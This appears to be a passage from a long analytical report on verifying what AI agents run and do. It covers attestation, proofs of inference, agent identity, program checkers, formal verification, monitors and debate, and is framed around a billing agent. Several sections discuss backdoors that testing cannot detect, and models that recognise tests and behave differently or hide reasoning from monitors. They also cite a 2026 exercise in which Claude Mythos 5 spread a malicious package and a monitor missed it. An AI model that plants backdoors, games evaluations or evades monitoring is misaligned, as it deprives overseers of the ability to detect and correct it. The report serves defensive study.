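The manufacturers replied that they do not promise protection against such attacks. Intel said that its memory encryption was never meant to protect integrity against someone with physical access, and that it would not list the first two attacks in the public catalogue of security flaws. It took the same position on the third in a separate notice, *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigations, and its *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* gives the same answer to another report of a physical attack. Intel pointed to a feature of its newer processors that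 gives additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM.

These replies are consistent with limits the companies had already published, but they exclude an important part of the threat that leads customers to use enclaves. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes an enclave as a way to keep a cloud provider from seeing what a customer computes, and the provider has the server in its building. Intel advises anyone relying on attestation to find out how well the owner physically protects the machines. It adds that owners can show which machines are theirs by identifying the certificates they hold.

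Attestation therefore works well for the manager against a remote intruder, but less well against a dishonest technician in the data centre. Good physical security does not remove every risk to the keys either. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software-only attack that extracted the secret at the root of attestation on one generation of AMD server processors.

### Checking without a trusted chip

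Before enclaves became common, researchers tried to check what a device was running without special hardware, by timing its answers. The verifier sends a random number, which sets the order in which the device reads its memory to compute a checksum. The designers make the checksum program as fast as the hardware allows, so that any extra work causes a delay.

Suppose an intruder has altered the device's code and kept a clean copy elsewhere in memory. The intruder's program has to redirect each of the checksum's reads to the clean copy. If this adds a third of a nanosecond per read, the answer arrives a tenth of a second late after 300 million reads.

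This test assumes that the verifier knows the device's exact hardware, that no faster machine is helping the device, and that network delays are small and steady. The attack by Wurster and colleagues redirects reads with almost no loss of speed, so the checksum must also depend on where the processor is fetching its instructions.

In 2019, Virgil Gligor and Maverick Woo showed how to establish a root of trust in software without relying on a secret in the device, special hardware or assumed limits on the attacker's computing power. Their verifier asks the device to evaluate a polynomial with random coefficients. They proved how much time and memory this requires on a realistic model of a processor, so a device that also had to hide malicious code would answer wrongly or late. The verifier must be close to the device, know its hardware specification and have a source of truly random numbers.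 The manager can't meet these conditions for a rack of GPUs in someone else's building, where a second machine might be doing the work.

#### Proofs of inference

A provider can also prove mathematically that a specific model produced an answer. It publishes a commitment to the model's weights, such as their hash, and supplies with each answer a proof that a model with those weights computes that answer from the given prompt. The proof software translates the computation into a list of equations, and any false step breaks at least one of them. The translation spreads any error so widely that the verifier can detect it by checking a few random points, without repeating the computation or seeing the weights.

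The verifier doesn't have to trust the provider's hardware, but must trust the mathematics and the proof software. Some systems also need a one-time setup that uses secret numbers. The people who run the setup must destroy those numbers, because anyone who kept them could forge proofs.

Checking a proof takes little computation, but producing one takes a lot. The system in *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (Suzuki, 2026) first generates a proof of several megabytes, then compresses it to about 1.5 kilobytes, including the public values. Checking it takes the same amount of work however long the original computation was. But the network has only 416 weights. In 2024, zkLLM's developers reported that their system for proving language model computations could prove one run of a model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes. At 15 minutes each, proving 1,000 of the billing agent's model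 calls one after another would take more than ten days.

Spot checks would reduce the number of proofs needed. The provider could commit to all its answers in advance, then prove that the promised model produced only those the manager selects at random. If a substitute model had produced one answer in twenty, selecting 59 answers would give her a 95 percent chance of including at least one from the substitute, and the provider would be unable to produce a proof for it.

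She could also have someone run the model again and compare the answers, as some systems do whenever there is a dispute. This requires access to the weights and a way to reproduce any random choices. Two machines running the same model correctly may still produce slightly different results, because different GPUs can round numbers differently.

#### Tests for a substituted model

Statistical tests need no cooperation from the provider. The manager sends a set of prompts, compares the answers with what the advertised model usually produces, and decides whether the difference is too large to be due to chance. She needs trustworthy reference answers, and the provider must not be able to recognise her test prompts, because it could then send them to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one.

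The audit in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* also flagged some correct models whose settings had changed, so a positive result doesn't prove substitution. Suppose one endpoint in ten runs a substitute model. Given the audit's error rates, a flag raises the probability of substitution from 10 to 52 percent if every honest provider has slightly changed the randomness setting. If every honest provider has instead changed how much the model reasons, a flag raises it only to about 12 percent.

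The manager can reduce this ambiguity by fixing the settings, if the provider lets her. The tests are still most useful for deciding which providers to investigate.

#### Verifiable execution traces

Most companies don't run their agent's model themselves. Their software sends requests to a model provider and acts on the replies. Grigor and colleagues designed VET (Verifiable Execution Traces) for this arrangement. They assume the main adversary is the host of the agent's software, who could change prompts, swap models or invent replies. They cite cases in which developers impersonated their supposedly autonomous agents for financial gain.

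VET starts with an Agent Identity Document, which lists the agent's configuration and the kind of proof each component must supply. An execution trace records every model output and every tool call, including the call's input and result. A verifier accepts an output only if its proof is consistent with the document. Different components can use different proofs, so an agent might use an enclave for its own software and another method for the model provider.

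For calls to a provider that involve secrets such as passwords, Grigor and colleagues favour Web Proofs, which use the encryption that already protects connections to websites. A notary helps secure the connection, so the host can later prove what the provider's server sent without revealing the secret parts of the exchange. The provider doesn't have to change anything. The overhead depends on the length of the exchange, not the size of the model, and calls usually take less than three times as long as ordinary ones. As a demonstration, the researchers built a trading agent that produces a proof for each of its decisions.

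A Web Proof could expose a reseller that claims to pass requests to OpenAI but answers them with a cheaper model, because the reseller would have no notarised reply from OpenAI's server. If OpenAI itself substituted a model, the proof would not reveal it, since VET assumes that each provider behaves as advertised.

The host can also control some of what the verifier sees by delaying outputs, suppressing them, or running the agent twenty times and presenting only the result it likes. Grigor and colleagues therefore say that VET authenticates an agent's outputs but doesn't make the agent independent of its host. The manager could limit this control by requiring the agent's software to number its actions, so that a missing one would be obvious. But a host that started several complete runs could still choose which one to present.

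### What an agent's credentials identify

An online service that deals with the billing agent may want it to present a credential, which is a signed statement. What the credential shows depends on what its issuer signed. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish four kinds of identity and list typical records for each, but each of these records leaves something about the agent free to change.

| Record | What it identifies | What can change without affecting it |
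|---|---|---|
| Hash of the weights | A trained model | The prompt, tools and running process |
| Hash of the system prompt | Part of an agent's configuration | The weights, and anything the agent reads later |
| Workload certificate | A running process and its key | What the process does next |
| Access token | Authority that a person or organisation granted | The model that uses the authority |

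A model card, the developer's description of a model's training and intended use, is weaker evidence than any of these. Otsuka and colleagues note that it gives no cryptographic guarantee that the deployed model is the one described.

Many companies lack even the basic records. According to figures cited by Otsuka and colleagues, only 21.9 percent of organisations treat agents as having their own identities, while 45.6 percent run them on shared keys. If the retailer's twenty agents share one key, a log entry signed with it shows only that one of the twenty acted. Otsuka and colleagues evaluated ten standards and guidelines and judged only one group, for certifying running workloads, ready for production. None covered an agent's entire life from registration to retirement.

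#### AgentDID

*AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a registry that no single company controls. A controller creates a key pair for the agent and records the public key on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers maintain. An issuer then signs claims about the agent, such as what it can do. When a second agent asks for identification, the agent signs these claims along with a nonce, a number used only once, so an impostor can't replay an old reply.

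These steps identify a key and whatever the issuer says about its holder, but not the program using the key, because the controller could replace the model and keep the key. Xu and colleagues accept that authentication alone is not enough. They cite a security analysis in which a malicious agent could attract most of the available tasks by exaggerating its abilities, without failing an identity check.

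The agent must also answer questions about its current state, such as its context and workload, when another agent contacts it. The answers are some evidence of what the agent can do at that moment, but they are less useful for establishing its purpose, because an agent can repeat Monday's instructions correctly and then fail to follow them. The security analysis also assumes that the controller and the issuer act honestly. If an intruder controls the retailer's registration system, a false agent can receive valid credentials.

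#### An agent whose weights come from its key

Suzuki's agent ties its key and its program together. A standard function turns the agent's private key into its 416 weights, so a different key gives a different network. When the agent registers on a blockchain, it proves that its public key and the hash of its weights both come from the same private key, without revealing that key. At every later step, it signs its new state and proves three things:

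- it used weights with the registered hash
- it started from the last state on the ledger
- it computed the new state by the fixed rules of the network

The agent ran for 2.36 days on a test network. The host had to resume it twice, but the ledger rejected none of its steps. When Suzuki substituted different weights in a separate test, the ledger rejected them.

This design also limits what a copy can do. Two processes with the same key can both compute a next step, but the ledger accepts only the first to arrive. It rejects the other because that step no longer starts from the latest state, so the agent has a single official history. The ledger doesn't establish which process is the original, though, and a thief with the key could extend the history as easily as the rightful host. Suzuki acknowledges that the host, which stores the key, can also stop or seize the agent.

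The design identifies a key and a program, and proves that the program took each recorded step correctly. But the program does nothing useful, because its weights are effectively random and untrained. The billing agent needs trained weights, and running a key through a standard function can't produce them. A developer could register the hash of a trained model instead, but then the key would no longer determine the weights.

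#### Fingerprints of behaviour

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scheme that is meant to cover conduct as well. The scheme records a hash of the model, measurements of its behaviour, a key, and the person who delegated authority to the agent. Agents built from the same release share a model hash, so the scheme uses the key to tell them apart.

Ramil and colleagues criticise an earlier scheme for treating the model hash as a label that a dishonest issuer could attach to a different model. Their own scheme excludes enclaves so that it can work on any machine, so no hardware confirms which model is running. It relies on the agent's behaviour to expose a swap. In one example, an agent is documented as responding in under 200 milliseconds, but its measured response time over 30 days is 220 milliseconds. They list a changed model, a malicious modification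 and a busy server as possible explanations.

The example shows that a single measurement establishes little. More measurements with tighter limits would help, as the paper says, but a substitute that matched on speed, refusals and every other recorded figure would still pass. Unlike a key or a hash, the measurements describe conduct, but only past conduct on the chosen measures. An agent could stay within every limit while updating the wrong service.

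### When a signature algorithm fails

Attestation reports, Web Proofs and agent credentials all depend on digital signatures. If someone finds a fast way to forge signatures for an algorithm, they can impersonate any chip or agent that uses it without stealing any keys.

This concern has become more immediate. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies did not name the algorithms. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, newer algorithms designed to resist quantum computers. Both are moving their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027.

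The retailer therefore can't tell from the statement whether the signatures on its attestation reports are affected. It can find out which algorithms its chips, certificates and credentials use, and ask suppliers when they will replace those algorithms.

Replacing an algorithm is harder in a chip than in a web browser. In advice reprinted in Design & Reuse's *NSA Advises Immediate Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography to Protect National Security Systems*, the US National Security Agency warns that owners may be unable to update the algorithms in a hardware root of trust after buying it, so some will have to replace the hardware.

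Newer algorithms can fail too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that researchers working with Claude Mythos Preview significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. No production system was using HAWK when the weakness was found. A verifier that can change algorithms without new hardware can respond better to the next such result.

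Old evidence can also lose its value. If an algorithm fails in 2028, someone could forge a report dated 2026. The retailer can guard against this by storing its reports now in a log protected by a stronger algorithm.

### The right model with the wrong goal

Suppose none of these problems arises, and on Thursday the manager receives a report from a genuine chip, with the right nonce and the expected hashes for the software, the weights and the system prompt. She then knows what is running on her server, but not whether someone repointed "billing-live" to the refunds service on Tuesday, because the report would be the same either way. In Li and colleagues' terms, the report is extra information that doesn't distinguish the two runs.

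Planted instructions wouldn't change the report either, because they would be in the agent's input, not in the software the server loaded. If the manager signed her instructions, the measured software could reject unsigned ones, but the model could still misread hers or give too much weight to something else.

Anthropic knew which models it was running in the cybersecurity exercises that went wrong in 2026. An attestation report would have confirmed that Claude Mythos 5 was the expected model while its malicious package spread to other people's machines.

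## Checking behaviour from outside, and who checks the checker

Attestation can show the manager which model is running, but she has to look at its work to find out how it behaves. Often she only needs to know whether a particular result is right, and checking a result can be much easier than checking the program that produced it.

### Checking one answer at a time

Blum and Kannan (1995), in *Designing Programs that Check Their Work*, turned this observation into a method. A program checker tests whether a program P, which is supposed to compute some function, gives the right answer on a single input x. It can also run P on other inputs. If P is correct on every input, the checker must almost always accept the answer for x, and if that answer is wrong, the checker must almost always reject it. If P is right about x but wrong about some other input, the checker may accept or reject the answer.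 Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the checker checks one answer and not P's behaviour in general. Blum and Kannan also wanted a checker to run faster than any known program for the function, so that it can't just solve the problem again, perhaps with the same mistake.

A test that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977 shows how this works for multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Suppose a program says that A times B is C:

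```
A = | 1  2 |    B = | 5  6 |    C = | 19  22 |
    | 3  4 |        | 7  8 |        | 43  51 |
```

The last number in C should be 50. To check C without multiplying A by B, the checker picks a random column r of zeros and ones. It multiplies B by r and then A by the result, and compares this with C times r. If C is right, the two always agree. With this C, there are four possibilities:

| r | Br | A(Br) | Cr | Verdict |
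|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Accept |
| (1, 0) | (5, 7) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Accept |
| (0, 1) | (6, 8) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Reject |
| (1, 1) | (11, 15) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Reject |

The test rejects any wrong C for at least half of the possible columns r. If column j of C contains an error, changing entry j of r from 0 to 1 changes the difference between the two results, so they can't agree both times. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, the schoolbook method takes a billion multiplications, while one round of the test takes about three million. Twenty rounds take about 60 million and accept a wrong answer less than one time in a million.

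This works only if the program has to commit to C before it receives r, since otherwise it could produce a wrong C that passes. Blum and Kannan use a more elaborate form of concealment to check a program P that decides whether two networks are the same apart from the names of their points. Suppose P reports that they are different. The checker secretly picks one at random, shuffles its names, and has P determine whether the result matches the first network. A correct P can always answer correctly if the networks are different. If they are the same, nothing in the shuffled network reveals which one the checker picked, so P has only an even chance of being right each time.

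A grant summary on Grantome describes program checking as a compromise between proving a program correct, which is hard, and testing it, which gives no mathematical guarantee. The project aimed to check solutions to problems that people solve with unproven heuristics. A language model is a heuristic of this kind, and a checker doesn't need information about how the model reached its answer.

The retailer can similarly check invoices by running the old and new tax libraries on the same orders and comparing the totals, no matter who wrote the update. This works because "the total is unchanged" is a precise condition. The check covers only the orders that the retailer compares, so it is safest to compare each invoice before it goes out.

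### Answers that come with a proof

Some answers are hard to check alone but easy to check with a little help from whoever found them. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024), Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues train models to provide that help. Their main example is the greatest common divisor, the largest whole number that divides two others. For 84 and 30 it is 6. The model gives this answer along with the numbers −1 and 3, and a simple verifier confirms two facts:

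- 6 divides both 84 and 30.
- 84 × (−1) + 30 × 3 = 6.

Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide the left side of the equation, so it must divide 6. No common divisor can therefore be larger than 6, and the verifier can confirm this without searching for a larger one.

The model can learn to write such proofs by imitating examples that the verifier accepts, or by trying its own and receiving a reward whenever the verifier accepts one. Training makes accepted proofs common on typical inputs. The verifier protects against wrong answers on every input and from every model, including a malicious one. A benchmark score is much less useful for this, because even if a model is right 99 percent of the time, its user doesn't know whether a particular answer is wrong.

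Amit and colleagues call these models "self-proving", but the model only supplies the proof. A separate program, the verifier, checks it by rules the model can't change, and someone has to write those rules for each kind of question.

### An agent that can't report success too early

A week of work doesn't produce a single answer to check. *Goal-Autopilot* (Deng, 2026) describes a system that breaks a long job into stages. A language model first turns the goal into a plan in which each stage has a check that a computer can run. A scheduler then starts a fresh session for every step and moves to the next stage only when the current stage's check has passed. The run ends with the system reporting either that it is done or that it has stalled.

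Deng proves that the system never reports a false success if three assumptions hold:

- **Gate soundness:** if a stage's check passes, the stage's condition is true.
- **Floor enforcement:** the system can reach "done" only if every check on the way has actually run and passed.
- **Plan coverage:** the conditions of all the stages together imply that the goal has been achieved.

The proof is short. If the system reports "done", every check passed, so every condition is true and the goal holds. The theorem is useful mainly because it identifies what a user has to trust, which doesn't include the agent's confidence in its own work. Each assumption can fail in the billing case. If the check for deployment is a reply that reads "succeeded", that check also passes when "billing-live" points to the refunds service, which violates gate soundness. If the plan has no stage about invoices, every check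 can pass while customers' bills change, which violates plan coverage. If the agent can edit the file that records which checks have passed, floor enforcement fails.

In an early trial, a weak model's plans failed three times to cover what the goal required. In one case the goal asked for a file called hello.py, and the plan checked for hellopy.py. In another, the goal listed several kinds of dangerous file path to reject, and the plan reduced them to one easy check. The agent passed the checks it had without cheating. Deng then added an audit, a 61-line script that compares the plan with the wording of the goal before work begins. It caught all three cases, but it looks for matching words, and Deng accepts that a plan could contain all the right words and still mean something else.

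The main experiment used 70 coding tasks and three models, with 1,050 runs of each system. Autopilot falsely reported success in 0.95 percent of its runs. The rate was 8.1 percent for Reflexion, in which an agent reflects on its failures and tries again. It was 25 percent for StateFlow, which, like Autopilot, divides work into stages but doesn't require checks to pass before the work counts as done.

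These figures make Autopilot look better than it is, because it rarely finished anything and a system that always stalled would have a perfect score. Autopilot stalled in 928 runs, and in 866 of those the audit had rejected the plan before the agent did any work. A manager who reads "done" wants to know how often such reports are true. Autopilot reported success about 90 times, and 10 of those reports (11 percent) were false, compared with 47 percent for StateFlow and 48 percent for Reflexion. This large improvement comes entirely from the easier tasks. On 50 tasks from real software projects, Autopilot reported success in five of 750 runs, and all five reports were false.

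### Proofs about whole systems

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed a more ambitious use of proofs in *Provably safe systems* (2023). A powerful, untrusted AI would design software and hardware and supply a proof that each design meets its requirements. People would use only the designs whose proofs pass a small, trusted checker. The AI can be far more capable than the checker, because finding a proof may take great ingenuity while checking one is mechanical.

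In 2024, David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues generalised this approach under the name Guaranteed Safe AI. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The certificate can bound the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out.

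Such proofs used to take experts years to write, which was a strong objection to such plans, but AI has greatly weakened it. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. Proofs about compiled code also help against an attack like Thompson's, because if a compiler inserted code that violated a proven property, the proof would fail. Diverse double-compiling, by contrast, can only show that the compiled code matches its source.

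Making proofs easier to produce leaves the other two parts of the problem. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, discuss a case in which an Anthropic engineer had Claude Opus 5.5 use formal languages to express the company's software for building agents. A couple of short prompts produced 16 sets of corrections. Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells verification services, welcome the result but say it doesn't establish that the software is correct. A checked proof covers only its own model of the code and its own specification, so the hard part is now writing these well.

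If the billing agent's world model gives the address of "billing-live", it would become false once someone repointed the alias. Supporters of Guaranteed Safe AI propose a monitor that compares the world model with what happens and switches the system to a simple, safe mode when they differ. This helps if the monitor can detect the difference.

The objection is more serious for dangers in the physical world. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof about the effects of a new molecule, for example, would need a detailed model of human biology and precise data about its current state, and that nobody has either. One reply is to prove something narrower, such as that a DNA synthesis machine won't start without a signed approval, which doesn't require a model of the immune system. But this gives less protection, since it covers one machine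 and leaves every other route to the same harm open. Defenders of the proposal also accept that securing the infrastructure people control would do little against an AI that built its own elsewhere.

Specifications raise a separate question, which is whether anyone can write down a concept like "harm" completely. Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues from information theory that nobody can. Let O be the truth about whether an action is harmful, and S the specification's verdict. The entropy H(O) measures, in bits, how uncertain the truth is beforehand, and the mutual information I(O; S) measures how much of that uncertainty the verdict removes. Young's theorem is that for an ambiguous outside concept

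I(O; S) < H(O)

so some information is always missing. Suppose that half of all actions are harmful, which makes H(O) one bit, and that the specification is right 90 percent of the time in both directions. It then supplies about 0.53 bits.

Young derives the inequality from a standard theorem about data processing and from the fact that the concept is external. The theorem shows only that I(O; S) can't exceed H(O). To conclude that it is strictly smaller, one has to assume that the specification never settles every case, which is the point in dispute. That assumption is plausible for "harm" but false for "the total on this invoice is unchanged". Young also suggests I(O; S)/H(O) as a measure of alignment, but a specification that labelled every harmful action safe and every safe action harmful would score a perfect 1, because reversing its labels gives the correct answers.

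### Backdoors that tests can't find

If nobody can write a full specification, testers can still give the model many tasks and look at what it does. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, a 2022 paper by Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim and colleagues, proves that this can fail completely when the person who trained the model is dishonest. That person can add a backdoor, a hidden change that lets whoever holds a secret key control the model's answers by slightly altering the input. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the key can feasibly find even one input on which the altered model and the unaltered one give different answers.

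Random testing gives good evidence about a model that misbehaves on one request in a hundred but none about a backdoor of this kind, because the inputs that trigger it almost never occur by chance. This first result applies to testers who can only query the model. The researchers also proved that, for one simple type of model, a backdoor can stay hidden from someone who reads all the weights and training data. To plant this backdoor, the dishonest trainer follows the training procedure and tampers only with its random numbers.

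Alkis Kalavasis, Amin Karbasi and colleagues showed in 2024 that backdoors can also be hidden from readers of the weights in larger neural networks and language models, though their method needs a form of code scrambling that is far too slow for practical use. In the same year, Goldwasser and colleagues found ways to remove some backdoors without detecting them. For example, suppose a model should compute a function f for which f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r), such as multiplying by 3. A user who wants f(7) can pick a random r, ask the model for f(7 + r) and f(r), and subtract. The model never receives 7, so a backdoor triggered by that input is not activated. This is closely related to Blum and Kannan's idea of running a program on other inputs, and it has the same limit, because few tasks people give a language model have this kind of structure.

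These theorems show that testing can't prove a model has no backdoor, but they give no reason to think that any particular model has one. The manager's best protection is to check results, because a check on each invoice works the same way whether the agent made a mistake or obeyed someone with a secret key.

A model can also behave differently without a secret key if it recognises that it is being tested, which is why Apollo drew no conclusion from GPT-6 Astra's good results. It would help testers to see whether the model had recognised the test.

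### Reading a model's internal activity

Many developers monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers, but this method is becoming less reliable. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey therefore wants monitors that inspect a model's activations.

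*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to translate a model's activations into ordinary language. The method trains two copies of the model. The first learns to describe activations in writing, and the second learns to rebuild the activations from that description alone. Both copies receive a greater reward the closer the rebuilt activations are to the originals. A description that left out what the activations represent would make them harder to rebuild.

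Anthropic used this method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The researchers confirmed their findings with independent methods. In a separate benchmark, AI agents had to work out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, and those with access to such descriptions did better.

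Researchers can also change what they find inside a model. The talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* gives Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an influential example. Anthropic found activations linked to recognising a test, suppressed them, and repeated some of its tests. The model then misbehaved somewhat more often. The repeated tests were therefore better evidence than the original ones, though altering a model's activations can also have other effects.

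The descriptions are not a transcript of the model's thoughts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being faithful or even readable. A description could help to rebuild the activations and still contain false details. According to Lindsey, Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools on models in use, but the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a main line of defence. Anthropic's team no longer has the main aim of explaining neural networks completely. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains.

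A monitor like this would help the manager most if the agent knew something was wrong and kept quiet about it. The monitor couldn't reveal the repointed alias, because the agent believes it is updating the billing service.

### Limits that hold whatever the software does

Young also proposes limits that don't depend on understanding the system. A circuit breaker cuts the power when the current is too high, whatever the connected machine is meant to be doing, and persuasion has no effect on it. Hardware could similarly limit a robot's speed, force and reach. Young presents this as a research programme and hasn't yet built or tested such a system.

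The retailer can limit which systems the billing agent can reach. If the refunds service is on a network with no physical connection to the agent's server, repointing the alias will produce an error instead of a wrong update. A network switch that the agent's software can reconfigure would give much weaker protection.

Such limits restrict the harm an agent can do, but they don't verify anything about its goal. They are also inevitably loose, because the agent needs some power to do its job. For example, an agent that updates the billing service needs write access to it, and that access also lets it get the bills wrong.

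### The regress of supervisors

Every check so far relies on a checker, which might itself be faulty. Gumbau Mezquita argues that this leads to a regress with no end:

1. A supervisor that examines only part of a system's behaviour can miss a violation in the rest.
2. To examine all the behaviour of a general AI, a supervisor has to be a general AI too.
3. Such a supervisor modifies itself, and no algorithm can decide in every case whether it will remain reliable.
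4. Adding a second supervisor to watch the first only moves the problem up a level, so the top of any tower of supervisors is uncertified.

He concludes that proposals for overseeing advanced AI cannot provide a supervisor that is both weak enough to verify and strong enough to detect every violation.

The third step is the weakest. The theorem assumes that every supervisor rewrites itself under a rule that sometimes destroys the property the supervisor is supposed to have. Gumbau Mezquita argues that a supervisor must be able to represent any computation, but a short interpreter can do that without ever changing its own code. The retailer can leave its checker unchanged, and attestation can confirm that the server loaded the same checker as last week.

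The first step assumes that the supervisor looks only at a fixed set of inputs chosen in advance. A checker that examines every action that matters before it takes effect is not limited to such a set. It could still misjudge an action, but Freivalds' test, which is far simpler than the programs it checks, is almost never wrong after 20 rounds.

He is right that any chain of checks ends with a link that nothing else in the chain has checked. Hardware attestation, for example, ends at its root of trust. Chains differ in how much the last link has to do and how thoroughly people can examine it. A few lines of code that compare two columns of numbers are a much better last link than another language model. Proof checkers are larger, but programmers have written several independently for Lean, so a mistake would have to appear in all of them to go unnoticed.

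### More checkers, or different ones

If no single checker is good enough, the retailer might use several. Spivack's diversity theorem concerns verifiers that are always right about the claims they cover and give no verdict on others. Such verifiers can together certify more than the best one alone only if they cover different claims. Spivack describes the required coverage as "non-identical" in *No AI Can Fully Verify Itself* but as "non-overlapping" in *Why Diversity Is Not Just Good — It Is Structurally Necessary*.

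A new verifier needs to cover at least one claim that the others miss. If one verifier covers claims 1, 2 and 3, a second that covers only 1 and 2 adds nothing, even though their coverage isn't identical. If the second covers 3 and 4 instead, it overlaps with the first but still adds claim 4.

The theorem also assumes that verifiers never make errors. Real verifiers do, so adding even identical checkers can help. For example, repeating Freivalds' test twenty times reduces the chance of accepting a wrong answer from as much as one half to less than one in a million. Each round makes a fresh random choice, so its errors are independent of the others.

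In a separate result about correlated failure, Spivack recognises that independence matters. Suppose two monitors each miss 10 percent of harmful actions. If their misses are independent, both miss the same action 1 percent of the time. If they always fail on the same actions, the pair is no better than one monitor. Two copies of the same language model reading the same log are probably closer to the second case, and a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning can repeat the agent's mistakes, as one did with Claude Mythos 5. A check that compares invoices and one that looks up the server's address would probably fail for different reasons.

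Spivack adds that diversity isn't enough, since a varied group can still be wrong together. Such a group can also raise false alarms. If any one of ten independent monitors can stop the agent, and each wrongly objects to 5 percent of harmless actions, together they would block about 40 percent of harmless actions.

### When a weaker checker is enough

The manager understands the billing code less well than the agent does, but she can still supervise the agent if each claim it makes is easier to check than to establish. Checking the claim "This is the smallest change that fixes the bug" may be as hard as finding that change. The claim "No customer's bill has changed" is hard to confirm across a million invoices, but one changed bill is enough to refute it.

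*AI safety via debate* (2018), by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, builds on this asymmetry. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a weaker judge decides who has won. In the billing case, the second system would look for an invoice that has changed. If it names one, the manager only has to compare two totals. In theory, with perfect debaters, a judge who can check only short arguments could correctly settle every problem in PSPACE, which includes the kind of problem that Gumbau Mezquita calls intractable for a verifier working alone. But the debaters have to solve those problems, and real debaters are far from perfect. A long argument can also contain a mistake that neither side can locate.

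Debate has some experimental support on questions that have no formal specification. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2025) describes a study by Samuel Arnesen and colleagues that trained models to persuade a judge. The training made the judge more accurate when two models debated, but not in "consultancy", where one model argues for its answer unopposed. The study covered only question answering, but the difference suggests that opposition helped the judge, and that making a lone adviser more persuasive doesn't make its listener better informed.

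An opponent can only point out what it can discover. If the second system reads only the billing agent's records, it has no grounds to object when the changes go to the refunds service. Someone would have to give it access to the table of addresses too.

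## Tying the system to what its principal wants

A table of addresses shows which service the billing agent changed. To judge whether that change was right, a checker also has to know what the manager wants, and people use that phrase to mean several things. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six possible targets for an AI system: a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests, and moral values.

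Suppose on Tuesday the manager writes to the agent, "Stop the billing alerts." The alerts have woken her several times a night, mostly because of one faulty test, and she means for the agent to silence that test. She ignores alerts at night and reads them at nine in the morning. She doesn't know that a few of them are for real overcharges.

| Target | What the agent would do | What a checker would need |
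|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Switch off every billing alert | An authentic copy of her words |
| Intention | Silence the faulty test | Her account of what she meant |
| Revealed preference | Hold all alerts until nine | A record of her choices and a theory of why she made them |
| Informed preference | Silence the faulty test, but phone her about overcharges | The facts she lacks and a judgment about how she would react to them |
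| Interest | Send the night alerts to a colleague on duty | Evidence about what is good for her |
| Values | Tell the overcharged customers | A moral standard and someone entitled to choose it |

Gabriel's example of excessive literalism is an agent trained to maximise its score in a boat-racing game. It went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. An agent that grasped its principal's intention would avoid this mistake, but intentions can be misinformed or harmful. The manager, for example, doesn't intend to hear about overcharges at night, because she doesn't know about them.

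The principal's behaviour is an unreliable guide to what she wants because many sets of wants could explain it. She may ignore night alerts because she thinks they are false, because she puts sleep first, or because she leaves her phone in another room. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), which restates Gabriel's list, adds that a person can click a link without benefiting from it or valuing it. Gabriel also points out that people with few opportunities may learn to want less.

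If the system follows informed preferences or interests instead, somebody has to decide which of a person's actual choices to correct. Gabriel argues that no amount of data about what people choose can settle what they ought to choose. He favours principles that let the principal direct the system within limits, and he wants people to select those principles by a fair process.

Gabriel mostly discusses one person with one agent, but the manager acts for a retailer, and her interest in a night's sleep may conflict with the company's interest in correct bills. Li and colleagues avoid these choices by treating whatever standard the principal sets as the goal. A checker can then compare the agent's work with a definite standard, but an agent that faithfully follows a bad standard will pass.

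### Who gave the instruction

Even the first row of the table requires more than the words of a message. A language model receives the manager's messages, web pages and replies from tools as one text. Software labels the parts, and developers train models to give some labels more weight than others. But the sentence "This is your manager, export the customer records" is the same text whoever wrote it, and a label is only as reliable as the software that attached it.

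A signature helps if an ordinary program checks it before the message reaches the model, or before the resulting action takes effect. Adding the words "signature verified" to the model's input would not help by itself, since an intruder can write the same words.

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose a way to sign the authority that a person gives an agent. They build on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the protocols that already let someone allow, for example, a calendar service to read an airline booking. In the billing case it would work like this:

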